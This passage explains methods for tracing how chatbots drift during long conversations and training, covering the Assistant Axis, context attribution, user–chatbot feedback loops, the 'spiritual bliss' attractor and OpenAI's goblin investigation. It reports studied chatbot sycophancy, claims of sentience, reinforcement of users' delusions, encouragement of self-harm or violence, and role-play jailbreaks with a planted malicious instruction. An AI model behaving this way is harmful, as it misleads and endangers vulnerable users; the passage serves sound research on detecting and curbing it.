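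Raw agreement flatters the coders when a category is rare. Suppose that two coders label 200 messages and each marks 20 as claiming awareness, but only 10 of those are the same messages. They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90 percent. Two coders who each marked a random tenth of the messages would agree 82 percent of the time (0.1² + 0.9²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

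Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.44 is too low to support a fine-grained claim about which turn came first.

A high kappa shows that the coders apply the categories alike, but they may share a mistake. When measuring drift, the timing of errors also matters. If the model mistakes irony for sincerity and the user grows more ironic during the conversation, the counts will show a trend that did not happen. Computing agreement separately for early and late turns can help detect this problem.

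Ko and Geiping used a language model to apply a codebook that included eight kinds of argumentative move. Between the first three turns and the last three, average agreement between the debaters rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the share of rebuttals fell from 16 to 6 percent. The codes also help interpret Claude Haiku's pull on its partners in the embedding space, since those partners began to comment on the conversation itself, as Haiku does. Ko and Geiping do not describe a comparison with human coders, so these results are less well supported than the embedding measurements.

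### Drift in the model's activations

If a model's weights are open, an investigator can also look for drift in its activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that shows how far the model has moved from its usual assistant character. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and oracle, and had the model answer 240 questions in each role, which gave 1,200 replies per role.
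2. A second language model discarded the replies that did not play the role.
3. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over all the tokens of the remaining replies.
4. They averaged the activations of the model answering the same questions as its ordinary self, and subtracted the average over all fully played roles. The difference is the Assistant Axis, v.

The position of any later reply on this axis is ⟨h, v⟩, the projection of its average activations h onto v. A high value means the model's activations are similar to those it has when it acts as an assistant.

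Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

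The model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written, so the data only partly support the idea, implied by the word "drift", that a model slides a little further each turn under its own momentum. The researchers embedded the user's messages and tried to predict the axis position of the next reply. The latest message alone explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. That movement also depends on where the model had been, and what the user writes depends on everything before it. In one conversation, Qwen had taken on the role of a broker in insider information. After a run of ordinary how-to questions, it was back in the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

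Distance from the assistant along the axis was loosely associated with harmful behaviour. The correlation between the axis position in one turn and the rate of harmful answers in the next had an absolute value of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The language model that judged harmfulness agreed with a human on 91.6 percent of 200 samples from a related test, but this figure doesn't correct for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, which does, would be 0.83 if both had labelled half the samples harmful and 0.53 if both had labelled only a tenth harmful.

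To test whether the position on the axis matters causally, the researchers stopped it from falling below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The formula raises any projection below τ to τ and leaves the others unchanged. With suitable settings, this cap cut harmful responses to role-playing attacks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. In a conversation much like the awakening example, Qwen had told a user with worried relatives, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Given the same user messages with the cap in place, Qwen hedged and did not encourage the delusion. An internal change therefore contributed to the behaviour, at least in these models, which are much weaker than today's commercial ones. If the transcript came from a closed model, feeding it to Llama would only show how Llama represents the text, which may differ from what the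 original model computed.

### Testing whether a turn caused the change

A sharp drop in similarity at turn 43 shows when the conversation changed. The cause may be the message at turn 40 or a file that the software retrieved, or there may be no specific cause. To find out, the investigator deletes or rewrites the suspected turn and compares how often the outcome occurs over many runs with and without the change, as with the saved memory. The investigator needs to define the outcome in advance and can use a codebook entry such as "claims awareness".

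What the test measures depends on how the investigator handles the later turns. If the investigator deletes the message at turn 40 and resamples only the reply at turn 200, the test measures only the message's direct effect on that reply, because the replies it shaped in between are still in the context. To include its effect through the chatbot's other replies, the investigator has the model regenerate every reply after turn 40 while keeping the user's recorded messages the same. Neither version shows how the user's later messages would have changed.

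Deleting a turn also shortens the context and can leave two replies in a row. Replacing the turn with a neutral message of the same length avoids both problems. A paraphrase is a useful second control. If it shifts the rate as much as deleting the turn does, the effect of the deletion did not come from the turn's meaning.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 627 tasks, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, with the instructions revealed piece by piece over several turns. Models often do worse this way than when they get all the instructions at once. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's messages and scored the final answer again. Replacing all the earlier replies raised scores by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller subset, the gain was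 0.069. It was almost the same, 0.068, when the placeholder was as long as the original reply, so the shorter context does not explain the effect.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. In 63.7 percent of these, at least one replacement improved the result. In pass-or-fail tasks, 48.4 percent of the failed conversations had a replacement that turned failure into success. These figures are less impressive than they look because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and chose conversations that had already failed. If any disturbance had a 10 percent chance of rescuing a failed conversation, six independent tries would rescue 47 percent, close to the observed 48.4 percent. They reran 60 of the strongest interventions twice to check that the effects were stable, but reruns with harmless edits would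 be a better comparison. Most single replacements changed nothing, which fits the idea that the result depends mostly on a few turns.

Repeated sampling gives more reliable estimates. *Thought Anchors* (2025) applied it to the reasoning that a model writes out before an answer. For each sentence, the researchers generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from the same point without it, then compared the final answers by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

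D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. The divergence D is 0 when the two distributions match. If the chatbot claims to be awake in 40 percent of runs with a message and 10 percent without it, D is 0.23. The two percentages are easier to read for a single yes-or-no outcome, but the divergence also works when many answers are possible.

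*Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a model may write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so a single deletion can make an important idea look unimportant. The researchers counted how many deletions it took before the idea stopped returning, and estimated its effect only from runs in which it never returned. Likewise, if the word "awake" is deleted from a chatbot's message at turn 60, the chatbot may say it at turn 61. Runs in which the word never returns may be unusual in other ways too, so the comparison may not isolate the word's effect.

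### Scoring every part of the context

Testing all 200 turns with 100 continuations each would take 20,000 runs. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about ten turns would also look significant by chance. Context attribution methods narrow the search by scoring every part of the context at once.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known method. It looks for the sources that led a model to make a statement, which can differ from the sources that support the statement. For example, if a model misreads a sentence in a document, that sentence caused the model's statement even though nothing in the context supports it.

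1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Make a number of copies of the context, each with a random half or so of the parts missing. Write vᵢ = 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is not.
3. For each copy, compute the probability f that the model would produce the original reply word for word.
4. Fit a linear formula, log(f / (1 − f)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Each remaining weight w is the score of its part.

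Suppose the method gives the saved memory about "Iris" a weight of 3, and the chatbot's claim to be awake has a probability of 62 percent with the memory present. Without the memory, the formula predicts about 8 percent. Because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, the penalty lets the method work with few copies. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the scores by removing the top-ranked sentences and measuring how far the probability of the reply fell. With two small models, their method matched or beat the alternatives, including embedding similarity. When they hid a malicious instruction in a document, the instruction received the highest score more than 95 percent of the time.

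The method requires token probabilities, which many commercial products do not provide. It also scores one exact wording, so a sentence that made the chatbot write "I have awakened" instead of "I am awake now" could score highly without having caused the claim itself. A linear formula can understate the influence of two messages when either would have been enough on its own.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a faster successor, AT2. It uses attention weights, the numbers that control how much a model draws on each earlier token. Simply averaging these weights gives unreliable results, so AT2 learns which of the model's attention components best predict the effect of removing text. It can then score a new reply without removing any text.

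Long conversations cause a further problem, because much of the context is the chatbot's own earlier output. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. Ordinary attribution points to the turn just before, which only confirms the cancellation. The real sources are the customer's health reason, given a few turns back, and an insurance record the agent looked up much earlier. The paper's method traces the statement backwards by finding the three turns that score highest for it, then repeating the search for each of those turns. It stops at messages from the user or the system, and follows a tool result back to the request that produced it. On a set of 685 conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38 percent to 82–94 percent.

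The method needs only a transcript, because an open model can stand in for the one that wrote it. But language models produced the reference answers, with human checks on a sample, and most of the statements to trace were specific facts such as dates and amounts. A tracer that does well on such facts might miss an instruction like "Drop the disclaimers and speak freely", which contains no fact for a later reply to repeat. Resampling the conversation without the instruction could still reveal its effect.

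## How user and model reinforce each other within a conversation

Sometimes no single message explains a reply, because the user and the chatbot have been building on each other's messages for a long time. In the awakening example, the user might remark at turn 60 that the chatbot sounds different today. The chatbot agrees that something has shifted, and the user, encouraged, asks whether it is waking up. The chatbot's agreement is now in the context, so its next reply builds on it. This is a feedback loop, in which each small step becomes part of the input and makes similar steps more likely.

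### A simple model of the loop

Let a(t) be how strongly the chatbot endorses the user's idea at turn t, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A simple rule for how it changes is:

a(t+1) = g · a(t) + b

Here b is the endorsement the chatbot would give without any encouragement, and g is the gain, or how much of the chatbot's endorsement in one turn carries over to its next. If the user's reply expresses p times the chatbot's endorsement, and the chatbot returns q times what the user expresses, then g = p · q. The loop breaks if the user is unmoved by praise (p = 0) or the chatbot ignores the user's enthusiasm (q = 0).

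Starting from a(0) = 0, the rule gives these values:

| Setting | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.8, b = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| g = 1.1, b = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| g = 0, b = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a gain of 0.8, endorsement settles at b / (1 − g), which is 0.5. With a gain of 1.1, each turn amplifies the endorsement it receives, so endorsement grows until it reaches the ceiling at turn 8. The chatbot in the last row has no loop, but has a stable trait of half-endorsing the idea whatever happens in the conversation. By turn 20, its endorsement is almost the same as that of the chatbot with a gain of 0.8, so we can't tell from the level of endorsement late in a conversation whether there was a loop.

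### Drift that levels off

Real conversations may behave more like the first row than the second. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stray further from their instructions as a conversation gets longer, as is commonly assumed. In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user kept asking for something more conversational or for a personal anecdote. After each of eight turns, the researchers computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the standard of good behaviour. The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing.

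They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = c + s · D(t)

This is the loop model in another form, with g = 1 + s. A negative s means that a high divergence tends to fall again, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force. Their fits give a gain of 0.04 for GPT-4.1 itself, −0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. The first two are practically zero, so one turn's divergence had almost no bearing on the next. But random numbers scattered around a fixed average would also give an s of about −1, without any restoring force. Each fit also seems to rest on only seven points, one for each change between eight turns. The experiment is decent evidence against runaway drift in this task, but it provides little evidence about how a loop settles down because it shows little sign of one.

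Reminders of the original goal helped in most cases. In simulated customer-service conversations, where the tested models played the customer, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6 to 12 percent, and another model rated the replies as better aligned with the customer's goal. In the rewriting task, the estimated resting level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the small Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the large one, contrary to the paper's general claim that reminders reliably reduce divergence.

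None of these conversations included a person who could be flattered. In the rewriting task, the user's requests followed a script, so p was zero by design. A person who wants to believe that a chatbot is waking up may add much more gain.

### The logs of 19 users

The best evidence about such people so far comes from Moore and colleagues, who collected the logs of their 19 users through a survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, half of which have 14 messages or fewer. When the researchers could identify a chat's model, it was usually GPT-4o.

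Five team members read samples of all the logs and drafted a codebook, which the team cut from 53 codes to 28 over three rounds of revision. The codes cover sycophancy, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, mental health, and talk of harming oneself or others. Gemini 3 Flash then read each message together with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 counted as a match.

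To validate the labels, the researchers checked 560 messages, 20 per code. Half were messages that Gemini had marked as matches and half were random. Gemini agreed with the majority of three human raters with a kappa of 0.566, slightly below the humans' agreement with each other (0.613). Agreement was much lower for some codes. For messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its abilities, Gemini's agreement with the humans was only 0.08. Two researchers also read all 133 messages that Gemini had marked as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

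The researchers found claims of sentience in 21.2 percent of chatbot messages and delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of user messages. The paper's text reports signs of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of chatbot messages, although a figure caption gives more than 70 percent. Both figures need careful interpretation because one of the six sycophancy codes, applied to 36.3 percent of chatbot messages, covers summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. More tellingly, chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages.

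The order of the messages fits a loop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. When a user treated the chatbot as a person, claims of sentience became 2.3 times as likely. In some cases the chatbot also went along with danger. It encouraged or enabled self-harm after 9.9 percent of messages that expressed suicidal thoughts. After violent thoughts, it encouraged violence in 33.3 percent of cases and discouraged it in 16.7 percent. (One passage puts encouragement at 17 percent, which looks like a mix-up of the two figures.)

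Moore and colleagues also tested whether a message matching a given code predicted how many messages remained, controlling for its position in the conversation. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, they continued for more than 50 percent longer.

Moore and colleagues found a correlation between chatbots' declarations of love and longer conversations, which does not establish that the declarations keep people talking. A lonely user might both invite declarations of love and talk for hours, whatever the chatbot said. Long conversations also give romance more time to develop.

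The sample also limits the conclusions. The researchers relied on reports of harm and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the data would not include someone who discussed machine consciousness with a chatbot for a month and came to no harm. They would need a comparison group to find out which of the 28 codes distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones.

### Who influences whom

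In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the timing of messages in logs from 19 users, recruited through the same channels, to estimate how much each side's delusional messages raised the chance of later ones. Their statistical model uses log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the next message is delusional. Each delusional message raises the log-odds by an amount that fades over the following turns. These increases add up, so the total rises higher when a new delusional message arrives before the effect of the last one has faded.

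| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

The user has a strong effect on the chatbot that is nearly gone after two turns, while the chatbot's effect on the user is weaker but lasts longer. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's effect on itself was the largest, at 1.09, which roughly triples the odds of another delusional message. The formula with p and q leaves out this effect on itself. A chatbot's own replies stay in the context, so it can keep a story going after the user's enthusiasm has faded.

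Mehta and colleagues then removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model. The fit became significantly worse, which they take as evidence that user and chatbot influence each other, rather than the chatbot merely echoing what the user already believes. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, changed by only about 1 percent, but with 390,447 messages even a small difference is statistically significant.

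This is evidence of Granger causality, meaning that one series helps to predict another beyond what the other's own past predicts. It can arise without any real influence. If a user spends an hour on a favourite theory, the subject alone may produce delusional messages from both the user and the chatbot. The language model that labelled each message also saw the three messages before it, so a wild claim by the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. This could account for some of the short-term influence that the analysis found. Having a language model label each message on its own would help to check this, though some messages make no sense without context.

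An experiment could settle more, but giving people a chatbot designed to feed their delusions would be unethical, as Mehta and colleagues point out.

### Simulated believers

Simulations avoid the ethical problem. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, invented a user who reasons perfectly, updating her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She is unsure which of two statements is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50 percent. Each round of conversation has four steps:

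1. The user voices one of the two opinions at random, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts, each of which has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot makes whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not it is true. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

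Each answer changes her odds by a factor of 1.5. To become 99 percent sure of the falsehood, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral, she needs twelve more answers in favour of it than against it. If u is her current belief in the falsehood, the chance that the next answer supports it is:

π · u + (1 − π) · 0.4

For a chatbot with π = 0.8, the chance is 48 percent at the start, when u is 0.5. If a few unlucky answers raise u to 0.9, the chance rises to 80 percent, and if early answers lower u to 0.1, it falls to 16 percent. Small accidents early in the conversation can determine what she ends up believing, even though the chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything.

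The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy (π). With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals almost never happened. They became significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of the conversations ended in one. For comparison, the researchers cite measured sycophancy rates of 50 to 70 percent in real models.

Their best control was a chatbot that made random claims with probability π, regardless of what the user had said. At π = 0.8, its chance of supporting the falsehood also started at 48 percent, but it stayed there when the user's belief changed. This removed the feedback loop but not the false claims. Spirals still occurred, but at every π above zero they were less common than with the sycophantic chatbot, so the loop itself made spirals more likely in the simulation.

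Two remedies worked only partly. A chatbot that could state only true facts caused fewer spirals, but it could still select the facts that suited the user. Warning the user that the chatbot might flatter her also helped, but spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery became so obvious that the user learned to discount it. When the user had been warned, the chatbot that told only the truth was more dangerous than the one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

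A simulation like this shows that a loop could produce delusions in a rational person, but not that one did so in any actual conversation. Chandra and colleagues also gave their simulated user no source of information except the chatbot, while a real user may have friends or relatives who dispute the belief.

### Testing chat products turn by turn

Tests on commercial chatbots can at least measure the model's contribution to the loop. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports 56 conversations of 20 turns each. The researchers used 14 opening messages, about conspiracies, manic ideas, homemade theories and AI consciousness, and tried each on GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the chat product and through the programming interface (API). Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user. Two research assistants rated the strength of each instance of good or bad behaviour from 1 to 3. The table gives the average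 total per turn.

| System | Harmful behaviour | Protective behaviour | Delusion reinforcement | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 | 6.59 | 1.98 |
| GPT-4o, chat product | 7.40 | 2.39 | 3.57 | 1.66 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5, chat product | 2.26 | 3.22 | 1.06 | 0.78 |

The API made GPT-4o look much worse than the chat product people used, and made GPT-5 look slightly better. OpenAI had offered both API versions as matching the chat product.

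Changes within conversations are more interesting than averages for understanding the loop. GPT-4o in the chat product began with less escalation and delusion reinforcement than GPT-4o through the API, but the gap had closed by about turn 15. One assistant noted a conversation in which GPT-4o calmed the user for five turns and recommended professional help, then began to escalate rapidly around turn 7. GPT-4o's suggestions to seek help peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent until near the end. The two chat products scored about the same on escalation and delusion reinforcement in the first few turns, so a five-turn test would have missed most of the difference between them.

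GPT-4o's behaviour looks like a strong feedback loop, but other explanations are possible. OpenAI has said that its product may switch sensitive conversations to a different model, which could change the tone abruptly. Kimi K2, which played the user, also had instructions to let itself be led into delusional thinking if the conversation went that way. This fixed the user's responsiveness at a high level, so the results show what these chatbots do with a very willing user. The two graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, although the main comparisons between systems held with either grader.

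The study also compared its October 2025 tests of GPT-5 through the API with August tests that used the same 14 openings. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as protective behaviour, and in October the ratio was reversed. The endpoint's name had not changed, so anyone who reran an August conversation in October could easily have blamed the user for harmful behaviour that OpenAI had since fixed.

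### Two chatbots and no user

If mutual affirmation drives the loop, two chatbots should be able to sustain it without a person. Anthropic reported such a case in the Claude Opus 4 system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing). Copies of Claude, left to talk freely with each other, drifted towards profuse gratitude and increasingly abstract spiritual language. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

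In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) looked for the same pattern in seven models from six developers. For each model, they ran five conversations in which two copies exchanged 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and a prompt that left them free to explore. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort each stretch into one of six phases, and counted the last two as bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the bliss phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

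Spiritual writing about technology is one of several possible sources of the bliss pattern. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) discusses conversations in which Claude 3 Opus called itself "bodhisattva of the digital aeon". It suggests that Claude may have been following associations between terms, since ideas such as the noosphere already link religion with visions of a technological future. This could explain the vocabulary, but not why a conversation that starts with "Hello!" would turn spiritual. Newer models may also have been trained on discussions of the pattern, which have appeared online since Anthropic's report.

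Another explanation is that post-training made the models warm and appreciative, and that two copies in conversation amplify this, each thanking the other a little more than it was thanked. In the debates run by Ko and Geiping, admiration between the speakers increased from the early to the late turns for four of six models, even though their task was to argue about topics such as zoos. Gemini Flash Lite's average admiration score rose from 0.06 to 0.21, while Grok's and Nemotron's fell slightly. Grok also mostly did not reach bliss in the free conversations, which fits the explanation, though the two studies used different versions of Grok. Claude Haiku fits less well, because its admiration roughly doubled in the debates but it seldom reached bliss. Growing admiration may be necessary for bliss, but it does not seem to be enough.

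Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor comes from the dynamics of dialogue rather than from any particular model. This is hard to accept in full, because three of their seven models rarely reached it under the same conditions. Dialogue probably amplifies a tendency that some models have and others lack. The open-ended prompt presumably matters too, and two copies of Claude given a specific task would be less likely to end up discussing eternity.

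The researchers also tested whether the conversations had lasting effects. They put each finished dialogue into a model's context, gave it questionnaires and harmful requests, and compared its answers with those it gave without the dialogue. Afterwards, models endorsed mechanistic explanations of the world less and the idea of a conscious nature more. Most also answered harmful requests more safely, and the improvement was larger after dialogues that reached bliss. Some of this effect may come from any long, calm conversation, since a dialogue about arithmetic also reduced the success of attacks on DeepSeek. Differences between models may also partly explain the larger improvement after bliss, because the dialogues that reached it came mostly from different models than those that did not.

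### Telling a loop from a stable trait

In the awakening example, the same kind of comparison can help distinguish a loop from a stable trait. The results below are invented and assume 50 replies per condition.

| Condition | Replies that claim to be awake |
|---|---|
| The original history, all 200 turns | 60 percent |
| Fresh session, memory on | 30 percent |
| Fresh session, memory off | 2 percent |
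| Original history, last question reworded neutrally | 52 percent |
| Original history, but the user now insists it is only software | 10 percent |
| Original history given to another model | 44 percent |

A stable trait would persist in a new session. The claim almost disappears there, but only when memory is off, because the saved note about "Iris" otherwise carries over part of the old conversation.

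The neutral rewording replaces a leading question ("You're awake now, aren't you?") with something like "What are you?" The claim remains common, so the last question alone did not produce it. Having the user make the opposite claim tests whether the chatbot follows the user. The drop from 60 to 10 percent suggests that it does, and that readiness to agree may be a stable trait. A feedback loop and a trait can therefore both contribute. Sycophancy, which a model can acquire in training, makes the chatbot amplify the user's claims within the loop.

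Another model continued the story in 44 percent of replies, so the conversation history clearly accounts for much of the behavior. If that model had refused every time, the investigator would have looked more closely at the original model's training. It is best to run the swap in both directions, because the second model might claim to be awake in fresh sessions too. If the original conversation took place in a chat product, the tests should use that product where possible.

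These results do not prove that there was a loop. A single instruction at turn 40 to play a conscious machine could produce the same table. In a loop, a small change to one reply should affect later ones through the replies in between. To test for this, the investigator can rewrite the chatbot's reply at turn 60 to be slightly more or less affirming, continue the conversation many times from each version, and track the difference between the two. In the simple model, a difference of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01 after ten turns if the gain is 0.8, and grows to about 0.26 if the gain is 1.1, unless endorsement reaches the ceiling first.

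When these reruns reuse the user's recorded messages, they measure only the chatbot's influence on itself. If a language model plays the user instead, its replies can respond to the chatbot's new outputs, but the feedback gain then depends partly on how readily the simulated user changes position, and the original user may have been much harder or easier to convince.

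## How training rewards and reused outputs amplify a pattern

The loops described so far leave the model's weights unchanged, so they affect only the conversation where they occur and any later chats that draw on its saved memories. A slower loop runs through training and can affect every user. Developers reward a style, the model produces more of it, and some of its outputs become training examples for the next model, which then starts out using that style more often. If a chatbot readily agrees that it is waking up, part of the reason may be that training rewarded earlier models for agreeing.

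### How a small preference grows

In reinforcement learning, developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal end point of training is:

p_after(y) ∝ p_before(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y. If answers with a certain word earn a reward δ higher than otherwise similar answers, training multiplies the odds of that word by k = exp(δ/β). Real training only approximates this. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, so a reward can amplify only what the model already sometimes produces.

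Suppose that people use the word in 0.1 percent of their answers, that the reward triples its odds, and that a share m of each new model's fine-tuning examples comes from the previous model. If a model starts out using the word as often as its examples do, the rates after reinforcement learning are:

| Share of reused outputs (m) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
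| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 20 percent | 0.30% | 0.42% | 0.49% | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| 50 percent | 0.30% | 0.60% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

While the word is rare, the product m · k works like the gain in a conversation. The product is 0.6 in the second row, where the rate levels off, and 1.5 in the third, where the rate keeps growing. In the third row, if the developers drop the reward after model 5, model 6 will still use the word in about 1.4 percent of answers because it learned from model 5's outputs.

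Measurements of such pressures are still rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for them and notes that the discussion currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

### The goblin investigation

The best-documented case in a commercial product comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company traced the source of its models' growing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Outsiders cannot check this account because they don't have the reward signals or the training data.

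OpenAI first looked into the pattern in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. These counts alone can't establish that the model caused the rise. Users might have been asking about fantasy games more often, and a word chosen for checking because it already seems frequent is more likely than most to show a rise. Giving the old and new models the same prompts would have shown whether the model was responsible, though not which part of its training.

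Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared the personalities that users could select for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for a playful and wise mentor, produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly, which seems right. This evidence is still correlational, since a playful system prompt may elicit goblin mentions without any special training, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may bring up goblins themselves. Replaying the same messages with and without the prompt would isolate its effect. Repeating this test on a model from before GPT-5.1 would show how much of that effect was new.

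OpenAI then used its coding tool Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the creature outputs higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks as an explanation, but answers with goblins in them are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have tested whether the word itself raised the score, without any retraining, by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in each output and scoring it again.

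OpenAI does not give the size of the uplift or the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2 percent is 21 (16 out of 21), and 21 coin tosses would land heads at least 16 times about 1.3 percent of the time. The result would be less impressive if OpenAI had searched through dozens of reward signals to find this one.

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward could not directly explain goblins in other conversations. The company tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion in both settings. For a rare word, equal proportional growth means an equal shift in log-odds, as one would expect if training had changed something that both settings share. OpenAI cautiously concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. The evidence is suggestive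 but correlational, since any other reward in the same run could have raised both rates. The most useful addition would have been a controlled retraining without the Nerdy reward. If goblin mentions had still increased in ordinary conversations, the explanation would have been wrong.

An outside experiment shows that this kind of transfer can happen, though not that it happened at OpenAI. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models to say "Goblin", training a separate copy under each of 15 system prompts, and then tested every copy under the other prompts. Copies trained under "You are a helpful assistant" said it under almost every prompt, while some others said it mainly under their own training prompt. Across this and three other behaviours, the habit spread less when the training prompt put the model in a state further from its default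 (the correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other). But when the models had first learned the habit without a system prompt, later goblin training under other prompts spread much more widely, and the gap in goblin use between the training prompt and the rest fell from 63.5 to 4.8 percentage points. So although a distinctive prompt like Nerdy might be expected to limit the spread fairly well, reusing goblin-filled outputs as ordinary examples might weaken that limit. However, this experiment trained the models on example answers, whereas OpenAI's account begins with a reward.

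OpenAI also searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These findings support the last part of OpenAI's explanation, that the model's own outputs re-enter training and make it more likely to produce the tic. But the search shows only that the examples were present. OpenAI does not report how many there were, how many a model had written, or how common goblins are in comparable human writing. Fine-tuning the same checkpoint with and without these examples would have measured their effect.

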